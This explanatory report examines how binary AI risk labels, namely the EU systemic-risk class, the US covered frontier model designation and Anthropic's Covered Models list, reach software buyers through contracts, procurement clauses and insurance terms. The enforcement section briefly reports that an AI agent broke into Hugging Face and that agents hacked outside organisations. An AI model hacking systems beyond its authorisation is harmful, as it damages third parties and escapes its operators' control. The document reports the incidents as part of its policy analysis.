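# How a yes-or-no regulatory label on an AI model spreads through contracts and insurance

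## What a yes-or-no risk label is and how it gets into contracts and policies

A risk label is an official or contractual yes-or-no status that marks an AI model or its supplier as needing special treatment. The European Union's AI Act has a label for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a US executive order of June 2026 created another, the "covered frontier model". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own list of Covered Models, which has no legal connection with the US label despite the similar name. Putting a label on a particular model or supplier is called designation. The EU and US rules concern developers and public agencies, but far more organisations buy AI than build it, and a label can reach those buyers through their contracts and insurance.

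A hypothetical firm sells note-writing software to US hospitals. The software sends each doctor's dictation to a Claude model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one company's software call another's), and the model returns a draft note. Because the dictation contains patient data, the firm has signed a business associate agreement (BAA), the contract that US health-privacy law requires of companies handling such data for hospitals. It has also arranged zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store the prompts or outputs.

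On November 9, 2026, Anthropic designated a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, as a Covered Model. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the web page listing these models, sets a default minimum of 30 days' storage for their prompts and outputs, including on cloud platforms that resell Claude. Unlisted models keep their existing terms, so the firm's product still works, but if an engineer switches it to Fable 5.2, its requests return errors. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* describes the workarounds. The firm can move to a "HIPAA-ready" API account, which keeps the BAA in force but stores data for 30 days. Or it can turn on ordinary storage in a separate workspace, where the new model runs but the BAA does not apply, so the firm may not put patient data there. Some eligible customers can get a temporary exemption.

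If the firm has promised its hospitals that no AI provider will store their patients' data, it must now renegotiate that promise, get the exemption or stay on an older model. The firm faces this choice because of one row in a table on another company's website, even though it has broken no rule and no regulator has contacted it.

### Labels, measurements, grades and approvals

Most of the official labels start from a measurement, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The measurement alone doesn't imply how anyone should treat the model. It becomes the basis of a label when a legislator sets a threshold and attaches consequences to one side of it. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set the threshold in their frontier-model laws ten times higher, as Sexton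 (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore above the EU threshold but below the one in both states.

The label also omits information. Two models can have the same label even if one was trained with fifty times as much compute as the other. A graded rating preserves more detail. For example, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors has multiple levels, and a contract can require a particular one.

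An approval means that somebody examined a product and found it acceptable for some purpose. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, works this way. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, an essay on federal purchasing, Tillipman (2026) warns against reading the US label as an approval. She calls it "closer to a classified risk label", meaning that the government has judged a model capable enough to need special handling. A supplier might still advertise the label as a mark of distinction, since only powerful models get it, but it is not evidence that the model passed a safety test.

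The wording of a legal definition determines which models it covers. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* traces a California bill, SB 1047, through its revisions. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, *or* any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have included capable models that needed little compute. The final version dropped that test and required more than 10^26 FLOP *and* a training cost above $100 million. The added cost requirement would have let models out of the class as computing became cheaper. The governor vetoed the bill, so neither version took effect.

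Labels also differ in what they attach to. The systemic-risk class, the covered frontier model and Anthropic's list all attach to a model. A supply-chain-risk designation attaches to a company, whichever of its models is involved. It is a US government finding that lets agencies exclude the company's products from certain federal contracts. The EU's "high-risk" category attaches to a use. A hospital might use the same model to sort emergency patients, which is on the AI Act's high-risk list, and to draft appointment letters, which is not. "High-risk" and "systemic risk" are easy to confuse, and a contract that mixes them up could put duties on the wrong party. A high-risk system can run on a small model far below the systemic-risk threshold, and most uses of a systemic-risk model are not high-risk.

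### Three routes to a buyer

A law can require a label to appear in a contract, and a flow-down clause, which a contractor must repeat in its own contracts with subcontractors and suppliers, can extend that requirement to them. Tillipman reports that the US Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" flows down to subcontractors at every tier. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, proposed a clause in June 2026 on protecting government data inside large language models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) report in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that its duties would apply to model developers who never signed the main contract. An earlier draft had instead made the contractor responsible for its AI provider's conduct. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* says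 the revision requires a flow-down that depends on each company's role.

The Energy Department's clause concerns the political neutrality of AI, and GSA's would apply to any language model that processes government data, so neither depends on a risk label. They show that a mechanism exists for putting AI requirements into contracts. One added line could tie such a requirement to a label, but these two clauses are not evidence that anyone has done so.

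The parties can also write a label into a contract without any law obliging them to. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* give public buyers ready-made terms, with a full version for high-risk AI and a light one for everything else, so the supplier's duties depend on whether the buyer classes the system as high-risk. Under the full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the supplier must set up a risk management system, hand over technical documentation, build in event logs and human oversight, and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the clauses' own requirements, all before delivery. The supplier must repeat the assessment if it later makes an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose, which could well include swapping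 in a newer model.

These clauses are a working document, not the Commission's official position, and public bodies choose whether to use them. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that private companies can use them too. Deal contracts sometimes refer to the measurement instead of the label. The IAPP's *Contracting around AI*, written by two lawyers at the firm Goodwin about two years after ChatGPT's launch, lists floating-point operations among the subjects that sellers of AI technology make formal statements about.

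Commercial pressure can have the same effect as a flow-down clause. A main contractor that certifies compliance to the US government risks liability under the False Claims Act, the federal anti-fraud law, if a supplier's failure makes the certification materially false. Tillipman argues that this risk gives contractors a strong reason to write their AI obligations into subcontracts and API terms.

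Finally, buyers and underwriters (the people at an insurer who decide whom to cover and at what price) can use a label informally to screen suppliers. A purchasing officer might drop a labelled model from the shortlist, or an underwriter might ask for another meeting before quoting. This route is the hardest to document because it need not involve a written clause, and the supplier may never learn why it lost the sale.

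### The terms a label can touch

A representation is a statement of fact that the other side relies on when it signs, such as "our product does not use a systemic-risk model". A warranty is a promise that such a statement is true, and often that it will stay true. If the model gets the systemic-risk label six months after signing, the representation was accurate when made, but a warranty that it would stay true is broken. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims, such as a patient's lawsuit over an incorrect medical note.

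Suspension lets a provider stop the service temporarily without ending the contract. Anthropic's commercial terms, as captured by the tracking site ConductAtlas, tie suspension to applicable law or to a material increase in the cost of providing the service, and exclude liability for the customer's losses. Termination ends the contract. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), a guide for companies buying AI, recommends a right to exit the contract after safety or compliance failures.

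A change-of-law clause sets out who pays, or whether the parties must renegotiate, when new legal requirements arrive. These clauses fit labels poorly because a model can gain a label without any change in the law. It may cross a threshold that was already in the statute, or a developer may add it to a private list, which is not law. The National Law Review guide recommends a broader mechanism for updating the agreement after major model changes as well as new regulation, which would cover more designations.

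An insurance application is a signed statement of facts that the insurer uses to decide whether to issue a policy. For life insurance, the application then becomes part of the contract, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Glossary*. A business application could ask whether the applicant uses any labelled model, and a careless "no" might give the insurer grounds to contest a later claim. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* advises reading whatever an insurer wants certified as closely as the policy itself. *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts*, a note from the law firm Taft, reports that companies already face questions about AI use when they buy or renew some liability and cyber policies. Those questions concern AI use in general rather than a particular label.

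An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. A sublimit caps what the insurer will pay for one kind of loss, within the policy's overall limit. The *sublimit* entry in the glossary of IRMI, an insurance publisher, gives the example of a lawyers' policy with a $500,000 limit and a 10 percent sublimit for punitive damages, which leaves $50,000 for them. A condition is a requirement the policyholder must meet to be paid, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. An insurer could attach any of these to a label, for example by requiring human review of everything a labelled model writes.

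Contract and insurance terms also depend on each other. If the hospital firm's policy excludes AI losses, the firm may have no protection except the AI provider's indemnity, as *AI insurance gap*, a note from the law firm Honigman, warns. A certificate of the provider's insurance is not enough unless that policy covers AI claims.

### Why buyers borrow someone else's label

Hardly any buyer can test a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. Tillipman writes that even US agencies generally lack the expertise, test environments and access to classified threat information needed to judge a model's hacking abilities. A hospital software firm has less of all three. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, see uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to companies adopting AI. They express the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as E(X) − λσ(X),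 where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the returns might vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation.

The paper does not apply the formula to labels, but it can easily be extended to them. A buyer who cannot estimate σ has to guess it, and can base the guess on a label. In an invented example, the expected return is 100, λ is 0.5 and the buyer guesses that σ is 40, so the purchase is worth 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 80. If a label raises the guess to 80, the purchase is worth 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 60, even though the model has not changed.

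A yes-or-no answer also takes little work to get. Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, and *Legal Considerations* counts it among the easier quantities to measure and verify. The buyer only has to check a list, or ask the supplier a yes-or-no question and file the reply.

The label uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. According to the paper, rules built on such nested proxies can drift away from their purpose as developers learn to get more capability from less compute. The label is even less suited to a buyer's needs. Regulators designed these classes with dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks in mind, while the hospital mostly wants to know whether the software will get a drug dose wrong, which the label was not meant to show.

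Critics of labels worry about what happens near the threshold and below it. A cliff effect is a jump in cost or contract terms at a threshold where the underlying risk barely changes. If an insurer charged more for software built on systemic-risk models, software using a model just over 10^25 FLOP would cost more to insure than software using one just under, even if doctors could not tell the two models' notes apart. Bunching is an unusual concentration of firms or products just on the favourable side of a threshold, which would be expected if developers kept models below it to avoid such a jump. False assurance is treating the absence of a label as stronger evidence of safety than it is. A hospital that takes "not on the list" to mean "safe" may be considering a model that nobody has assessed, or one whose developer keeps no list.

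## The EU's systemic-risk class and the customers of the models in it

The EU's systemic-risk label puts duties on a model's provider, the AI Act's term for the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU. A firm that builds software on someone else's model gets little from the label. If the model is closed, meaning that customers can't download it, the Act entitles the firm to the same documents whether or not the model has the label. The label matters more to customers of open-source models, and to the few customers who retrain a model so heavily that they become providers themselves.

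### How a model enters the class

Under the current text of *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory note that Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the recital, training computation includes the first large training run and later steps that improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

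A small increase in training data can move a model over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes that it belongs in the class.

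Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the two weeks can start before the model is ready to sell. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

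The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. If a software firm has given a client a warranty against using systemic-risk models, and the model it uses is designated, the firm would have to change models or renegotiate.

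Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list yet. Its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) neither names a labelled model nor links to a list. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of "AI models with systemic risks and foundation models", but it doesn't separate the two categories or show which of the companies' models have the label.

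A model's legal status comes from Article 51, not from the list, so a model missing from the list may still be in the class. A customer who needs a dependable answer should get a representation of the model's status from the provider in the contract.

### Which duties reach customers

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act places four extra duties on providers of labelled models, according to the copy of the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Providers must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

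Customers benefit indirectly from these obligations, since a model with better security is safer to build on. But Article 55 gives them no right to see the test results, and the incident reports go to the authorities.

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code also covers a provider's internal organisation, for example by putting risk-management resources under the oversight of its management bodies (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has not (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). A provider that hasn't signed isn't necessarily breaking the law, because it may show compliance by other means. A signature is still tempting as a second yes-or-no label, because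 a purchasing officer can check it in a minute.

The provider's duty to customers comes from the European Commission's *Article 53*, which applies to general-purpose models with or without the systemic-risk label. The provider must give documentation to any firm that intends to build the model into its own AI system. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that these firms need to understand the model to integrate it and to meet their own legal obligations.

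The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents. The firm gets a description of the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools needed for integration. It also gets information on the training data, including its type and origin. Annex XII does not require disclosure of the training compute or the model's systemic-risk status. A firm that receives the parameter count but not the token count can't do the rough calculation above.

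A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence, with its weights and architecture public, doesn't have to prepare these documents unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. So a developer building on an open model has a right to the documents only if the model is in that class.

### One firm, three models

A hypothetical company in Ghent sells writing software to city councils. It starts with a closed model in the systemic-risk class, which it uses through an API. The provider must give the company the Annex XII documents. If the model is involved in a serious incident at another customer, the provider must tell the AI Office, but the company will hear about it only if its contract requires notice or the provider chooses to tell it.

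The firm then switches to a cheaper closed model without the label. It can still demand the same documents, but Article 55 does not require this model's provider to do the extra testing and security work. Later the firm tries an unlabelled open-source model, which it downloads and runs on its own servers. It has no right to the documents for this model, though the provider must still publish a summary of the training content.

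| | Closed, labelled | Closed, unlabelled | Open-source, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XII documents for the firm | Required | Required | Not required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required | Required |
| Article 55 testing and security | Required, but no right to see the results | Not required | Not required |
| Serious-incident reports under Article 55 | To authorities, not to the firm | Not required | Not required |
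| Warranty or indemnity under Articles 53 and 55 | None | None | None |

Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, so for now even the required documents may be missing.

The last row of the table matters most to the firm's lawyers. Neither article requires a provider to promise customers anything about the model's performance, to cover their losses, or to warn them that the model's status has changed. Customers who want such promises have to negotiate them. A provider might use its Article 55 work as a selling point and offer better terms on a labelled model, or it might pass on the cost of compliance. Both are plausible, but there is no documented case of a provider changing its customer terms because of the systemic-risk class.

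### When a customer becomes a provider

The Ghent firm may want to fine-tune its model by training it further on a collection of council letters. If it changes the model enough, the law treats the firm as a provider, though not every modification has this effect, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

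If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP on its changes to pass the limit. That would take about 290,000 days on one chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 290 days on a thousand such chips. Fine-tuning on council letters might take 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the limit, or about a month on one chip.

Often the firm won't know the original figure, since Annex XII doesn't require the provider to disclose it. If the firm can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed number. For a systemic-risk model, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25. For any other general-purpose model, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. A customer of an unlabelled model can therefore become a provider with a hundredth of the compute that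 a customer of a systemic-risk model would need. A hundred of the same chips would reach the lower number in ten days but would need more than two and a half years to reach the higher one.

However, a firm that crosses the line by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties of that class, including notification and those in Article 55. With an ordinary model, it mainly has to document its own changes.

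The guidelines are not binding, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025), a law-firm memo, describes the criteria as indicative. A firm that modifies a model using well below a third of the original training compute therefore has a good argument, but no guarantee, that it isn't a provider. A careful customer might ask for its contract to state the original model's training compute, because the test that applies depends on it.

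### The contract templates for public buyers

The high-risk class, rather than the systemic-risk class, may well decide which contract a city council signs when it buys the Ghent firm's software. The choice between the full and light versions of the EU's model contractual clauses depends on whether the buyer's use is high-risk, and the model's training compute doesn't affect it.

If the council uses the product to draft job advertisements, the light version fits. If it uses the same product, on the same model, to sort applicants' CVs, it needs the full version, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among its high-risk examples. The firm must then give the council technical documentation and meet the full version's other duties. The council would still need the full version if the product ran on a small model instead of a systemic-risk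 one.

The clauses can also bind a supplier before the law does. The Act's high-risk rules have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to the Commission's enforcement announcement. A council that signs the full version of the clauses in 2026 can hold its supplier to similar duties from the start of the contract.

The systemic-risk label has an indirect effect here. To document a CV-sorting system properly, the firm needs information that only the model's developer has. If the model is closed, or is open-source with the label, the firm can insist on the Annex XII documents and use them for its own paperwork. If the model is open-source without the label, the firm may be unable to complete the documentation it has promised the council. This conclusion comes from reading the clauses and the Act together, and no such dispute has been reported.

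### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers of new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

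*Article 93* gives the European Commission the power that could hurt customers most, which is to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The power covers general-purpose models with or without the label, so customers of unlabelled models are exposed too. If a model has the label, the Commission can also act when an evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk. In that case, it can close the matter by accepting the provider's commitments to reduce the risk and making them binding.

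Article 93 provides no notice period, transition or compensation for firms that have built on the model. If the model suddenly became unavailable, the Ghent firm would have only the remedies in its contract. Those would be very limited under terms like Anthropic's, which exclude liability for the customer's losses.

No restriction or recall has reached customers so far, according to the published accounts, which describe requests for information and an investigation. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, and that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

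The AI Office has opened a channel for firms that build on general-purpose models to report a provider's breaches. They can use it for failings in documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So the Ghent firm could report a provider that refused to send its documents. It could also report a suspected breach of Article 55, even though it has no right to see the evaluations that would prove one.

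The events of July 2026 show how late a customer might learn of a problem. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The legal basis is uncertain because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

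The AI Office also has limited capacity. Soares found it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team. She quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who wants the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but a software firm with a complaint about missing paperwork from a minor provider could wait a long time.

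### Does the class track risk?

Critics object that the class measures compute instead of risk. The compute threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

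A fixed compute threshold misclassifies models in both directions. As training runs grow, the class takes in models far less advanced than the best of their day, even though the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. Efficient training can also keep a dangerous model below the threshold, and some developers may train efficiently for that reason.

The Act's defenders can answer that compute only creates a presumption. Recital 111 calls it "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. When the European Commission designates a model, it must also consider the size and quality of the model's training data, its test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. In an answer about AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold as the technology develops.

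Under one of the criteria, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This gives the Commission a reason to consider designating the model, but doesn't by itself put the model in the class. A firm could choose a modest, unlabelled model and see it designated later, partly because thousands of other firms chose it too.

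This answer is legally correct but weaker in practice, because the power corrects nothing unless the Commission uses it. In February 2026 the Commission gave lower priority to further rules on the designation criteria, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi (2026), *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The existing criteria remain in force, but the accounts of enforcement in autumn 2026 don't mention any model the Commission designated on grounds other than compute. A customer that sees the label today should assume it reflects the size of the training run and ask separately about the risks that matter for its own product.

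## The US "covered frontier model" label and procurement

The US label depends on how good a model is at hacking, whereas the EU class depends mainly on the size of the training run. The US government keeps both the test and the threshold secret. The label places no duties on a model's buyers, but Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, expects it to affect them anyway, because the government buys a great deal of AI and can write its preferences into contracts. No solicitation or contract that mentions the label has become public yet.

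### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the scheme. The NSA is the US electronic spying agency, and CISA helps civilian agencies and utilities defend their networks.

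The agencies had to develop "a classified benchmarking process" (secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities) and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold after consulting officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon. The order gives no public definition of the label, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out, so buyers can't look up an American equivalent of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

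The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, it could give the government access from 30 January. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tillipman.

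Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Under a later section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that thinks the NSA director has labelled its model wrongly therefore has no remedy under the order.

Developers can decline to take part in the access program, but they can't decline the label, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The text supports him, since the NSA director's decision doesn't depend on a request from the developer, and the NSA can test a model that is already on sale. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not know that its model is labelled.

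The order also directs CISA to help public authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A utility looking for software flaws in its own network might read the label as a recommendation, even though a cautious purchasing officer might read it as a reason to avoid the model.

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, tested unreleased models for the government. It had public agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Tillipman reports that it had completed more than 40 assessments. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter about these reports. If the reports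 are right, buyers lost a public source of information about what models can do when the government was starting to build a secret one.

### The unpublished framework

The White House had until 1 August to finish the framework. An official said it had met the deadline but declined to say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, three sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order doesn't require publication. Companies left out of the briefings could face a "complicated choice" about whether to opt in (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), because they would be joining a scheme whose terms they hadn't read.

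The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. No outlet has reported a release since.

It isn't clear how much of the scheme is running. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that his remarks did not establish that companies had begun handing over models under the programme. The article also reports that the White House has excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The public record doesn't name any model that the NSA director has designated.

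According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), about 100 organisations have early access to frontier models, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them. Being one of these trusted partners is another yes-or-no status with commercial value, because a security company that has it can start building on a new model before its competitors can.

Cooperating with the government can delay customers' access to a model, as happened with GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners, and news that the government had approved a broad launch came on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats this as evidence that the scheme is voluntary in name only.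 Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The think tank argues that OpenAI could hardly have missed the warning.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on OpenAI but less so about the label, because no public evidence shows that the government had classed GPT-5.6 as a covered frontier model or that such a finding prompted the request. Whether or not the label played a part, a customer whose own product launch depended on GPT-5.6 lost about two weeks.

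In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate accord with the White House, which is also voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. A contract that requires a developer to "participate in the White House's voluntary AI framework" should name either the accord or the order's scheme, because the phrase could refer to either.

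### How a voluntary scheme becomes a condition of sale

Tillipman starts from the premise that a designation has no effect until someone attaches consequences to it. The government can attach them as a customer, even where it has disclaimed the power to do so as a regulator. She describes three ways it could do this.

No federal purchasing law mentions covered frontier models, but Congress could pass one. One model is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that their products met the standard, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. Building one accessible product was cheaper than keeping a separate version for the government, so the rule also changed software that the government didn't buy.

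The president could also act without Congress. An executive order leads to a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, and then to new purchasing rules and contract clauses. This process took less than ten months for political neutrality in AI. The president signed an order against "woke AI" in July 2025, OMB issued its memo in December, and the Department of Energy had a contract clause ready by May 2026. Tillipman also cites a national security memorandum of June 2026, which tells defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. The memorandum covers even companies that work only as subcontractors.

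Her precedents for this route are FedRAMP, the authorisation programme for cloud services, and CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification. FedRAMP began as OMB guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and was later written into law by Congress. CMMC goes back to a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information, and Pentagon contracts can now require a particular level of certification. But industry narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years, so a requirement that starts this way can change a lot before it takes effect.

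The least visible route into procurement needs no new rule. When scoring bids, an agency can give companies credit for taking part in the framework. The contracting officer, who signs for the government, can consider participation when deciding whether a company is capable of doing the work. A prime contractor, which holds the main contract with the agency, can require its suppliers to participate.

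Whichever route it takes, the preference can work as a floor, which a bidder must meet to win, or as what Tillipman calls a discriminator, which gives a bidder an advantage in scoring. Suppose an agency marks bids out of 100 and reserves 5 points for products whose model developer took part in the framework. One bidder earns 84 points on everything else and gets the 5, for 89. A competitor earns 87 and gets none, so it loses despite scoring higher on everything else. Under a floor, the competitor would have been ineligible. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because companies adapt to it before anyone has announced a requirement, and an agency can turn it into a floor later.

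Tillipman's precedents fit the framework imperfectly. Suppliers could read the accessibility standard, FedRAMP's security baseline and the CMMC levels, see where they fell short and fix it. They can't do that with a secret threshold, and it isn't obvious which side of it they should want to be on. Participation is easier to turn into a requirement, because the developer knows whether it took part. Tillipman treats participation as the credential and the label as a warning. If she is right, federal contracts are more likely to include a condition about the developer's participation than one about the model's label.

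A minimum requirement based on participation would hurt companies that the government never invited. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller labs have complained about the secrecy. Software companies that use uninvited developers' models would also be at a disadvantage, because they can't participate on a developer's behalf.

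### One federal contract, from the agency to the API

The Department of Energy's neutrality clause shows how an AI requirement moves down a supply chain. The full text is in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's purchasing staff. The clause applies where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. It doesn't apply to national security systems or, for now, to the "management and operating" contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

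Suppose the department hires a contractor to sort thousands of public comments on energy projects. The contractor licenses sorting software from a small company, and that software sends each comment to a large language model through an API.

By signing the clause, the Virginia company promises that the AI will be truthful and politically neutral by default, and that it will give advance written notice of material changes to the model that are likely to affect its accuracy, neutrality or safety. The company must also recheck the system every year. These promises are "material", which makes them conditions of payment. If the department finds a serious breach, it sends a notice and sets a deadline for fixing it. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend some of the AI's functions, record the failure in the company's performance history or pursue termination. The company also risks liability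 under the False Claims Act if it certifies something false, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.

The clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier, so the Virginia company must repeat it in its contract with the Ohio company, substituting its own representatives for the contracting officer. The Ohio company must then give the same notice of changes. If it has fine-tuned the model, it must be ready to explain what it changed and how that affects the model's behaviour. The clause contains no indemnity, but a prime contractor facing fraud claims will probably ask for one.

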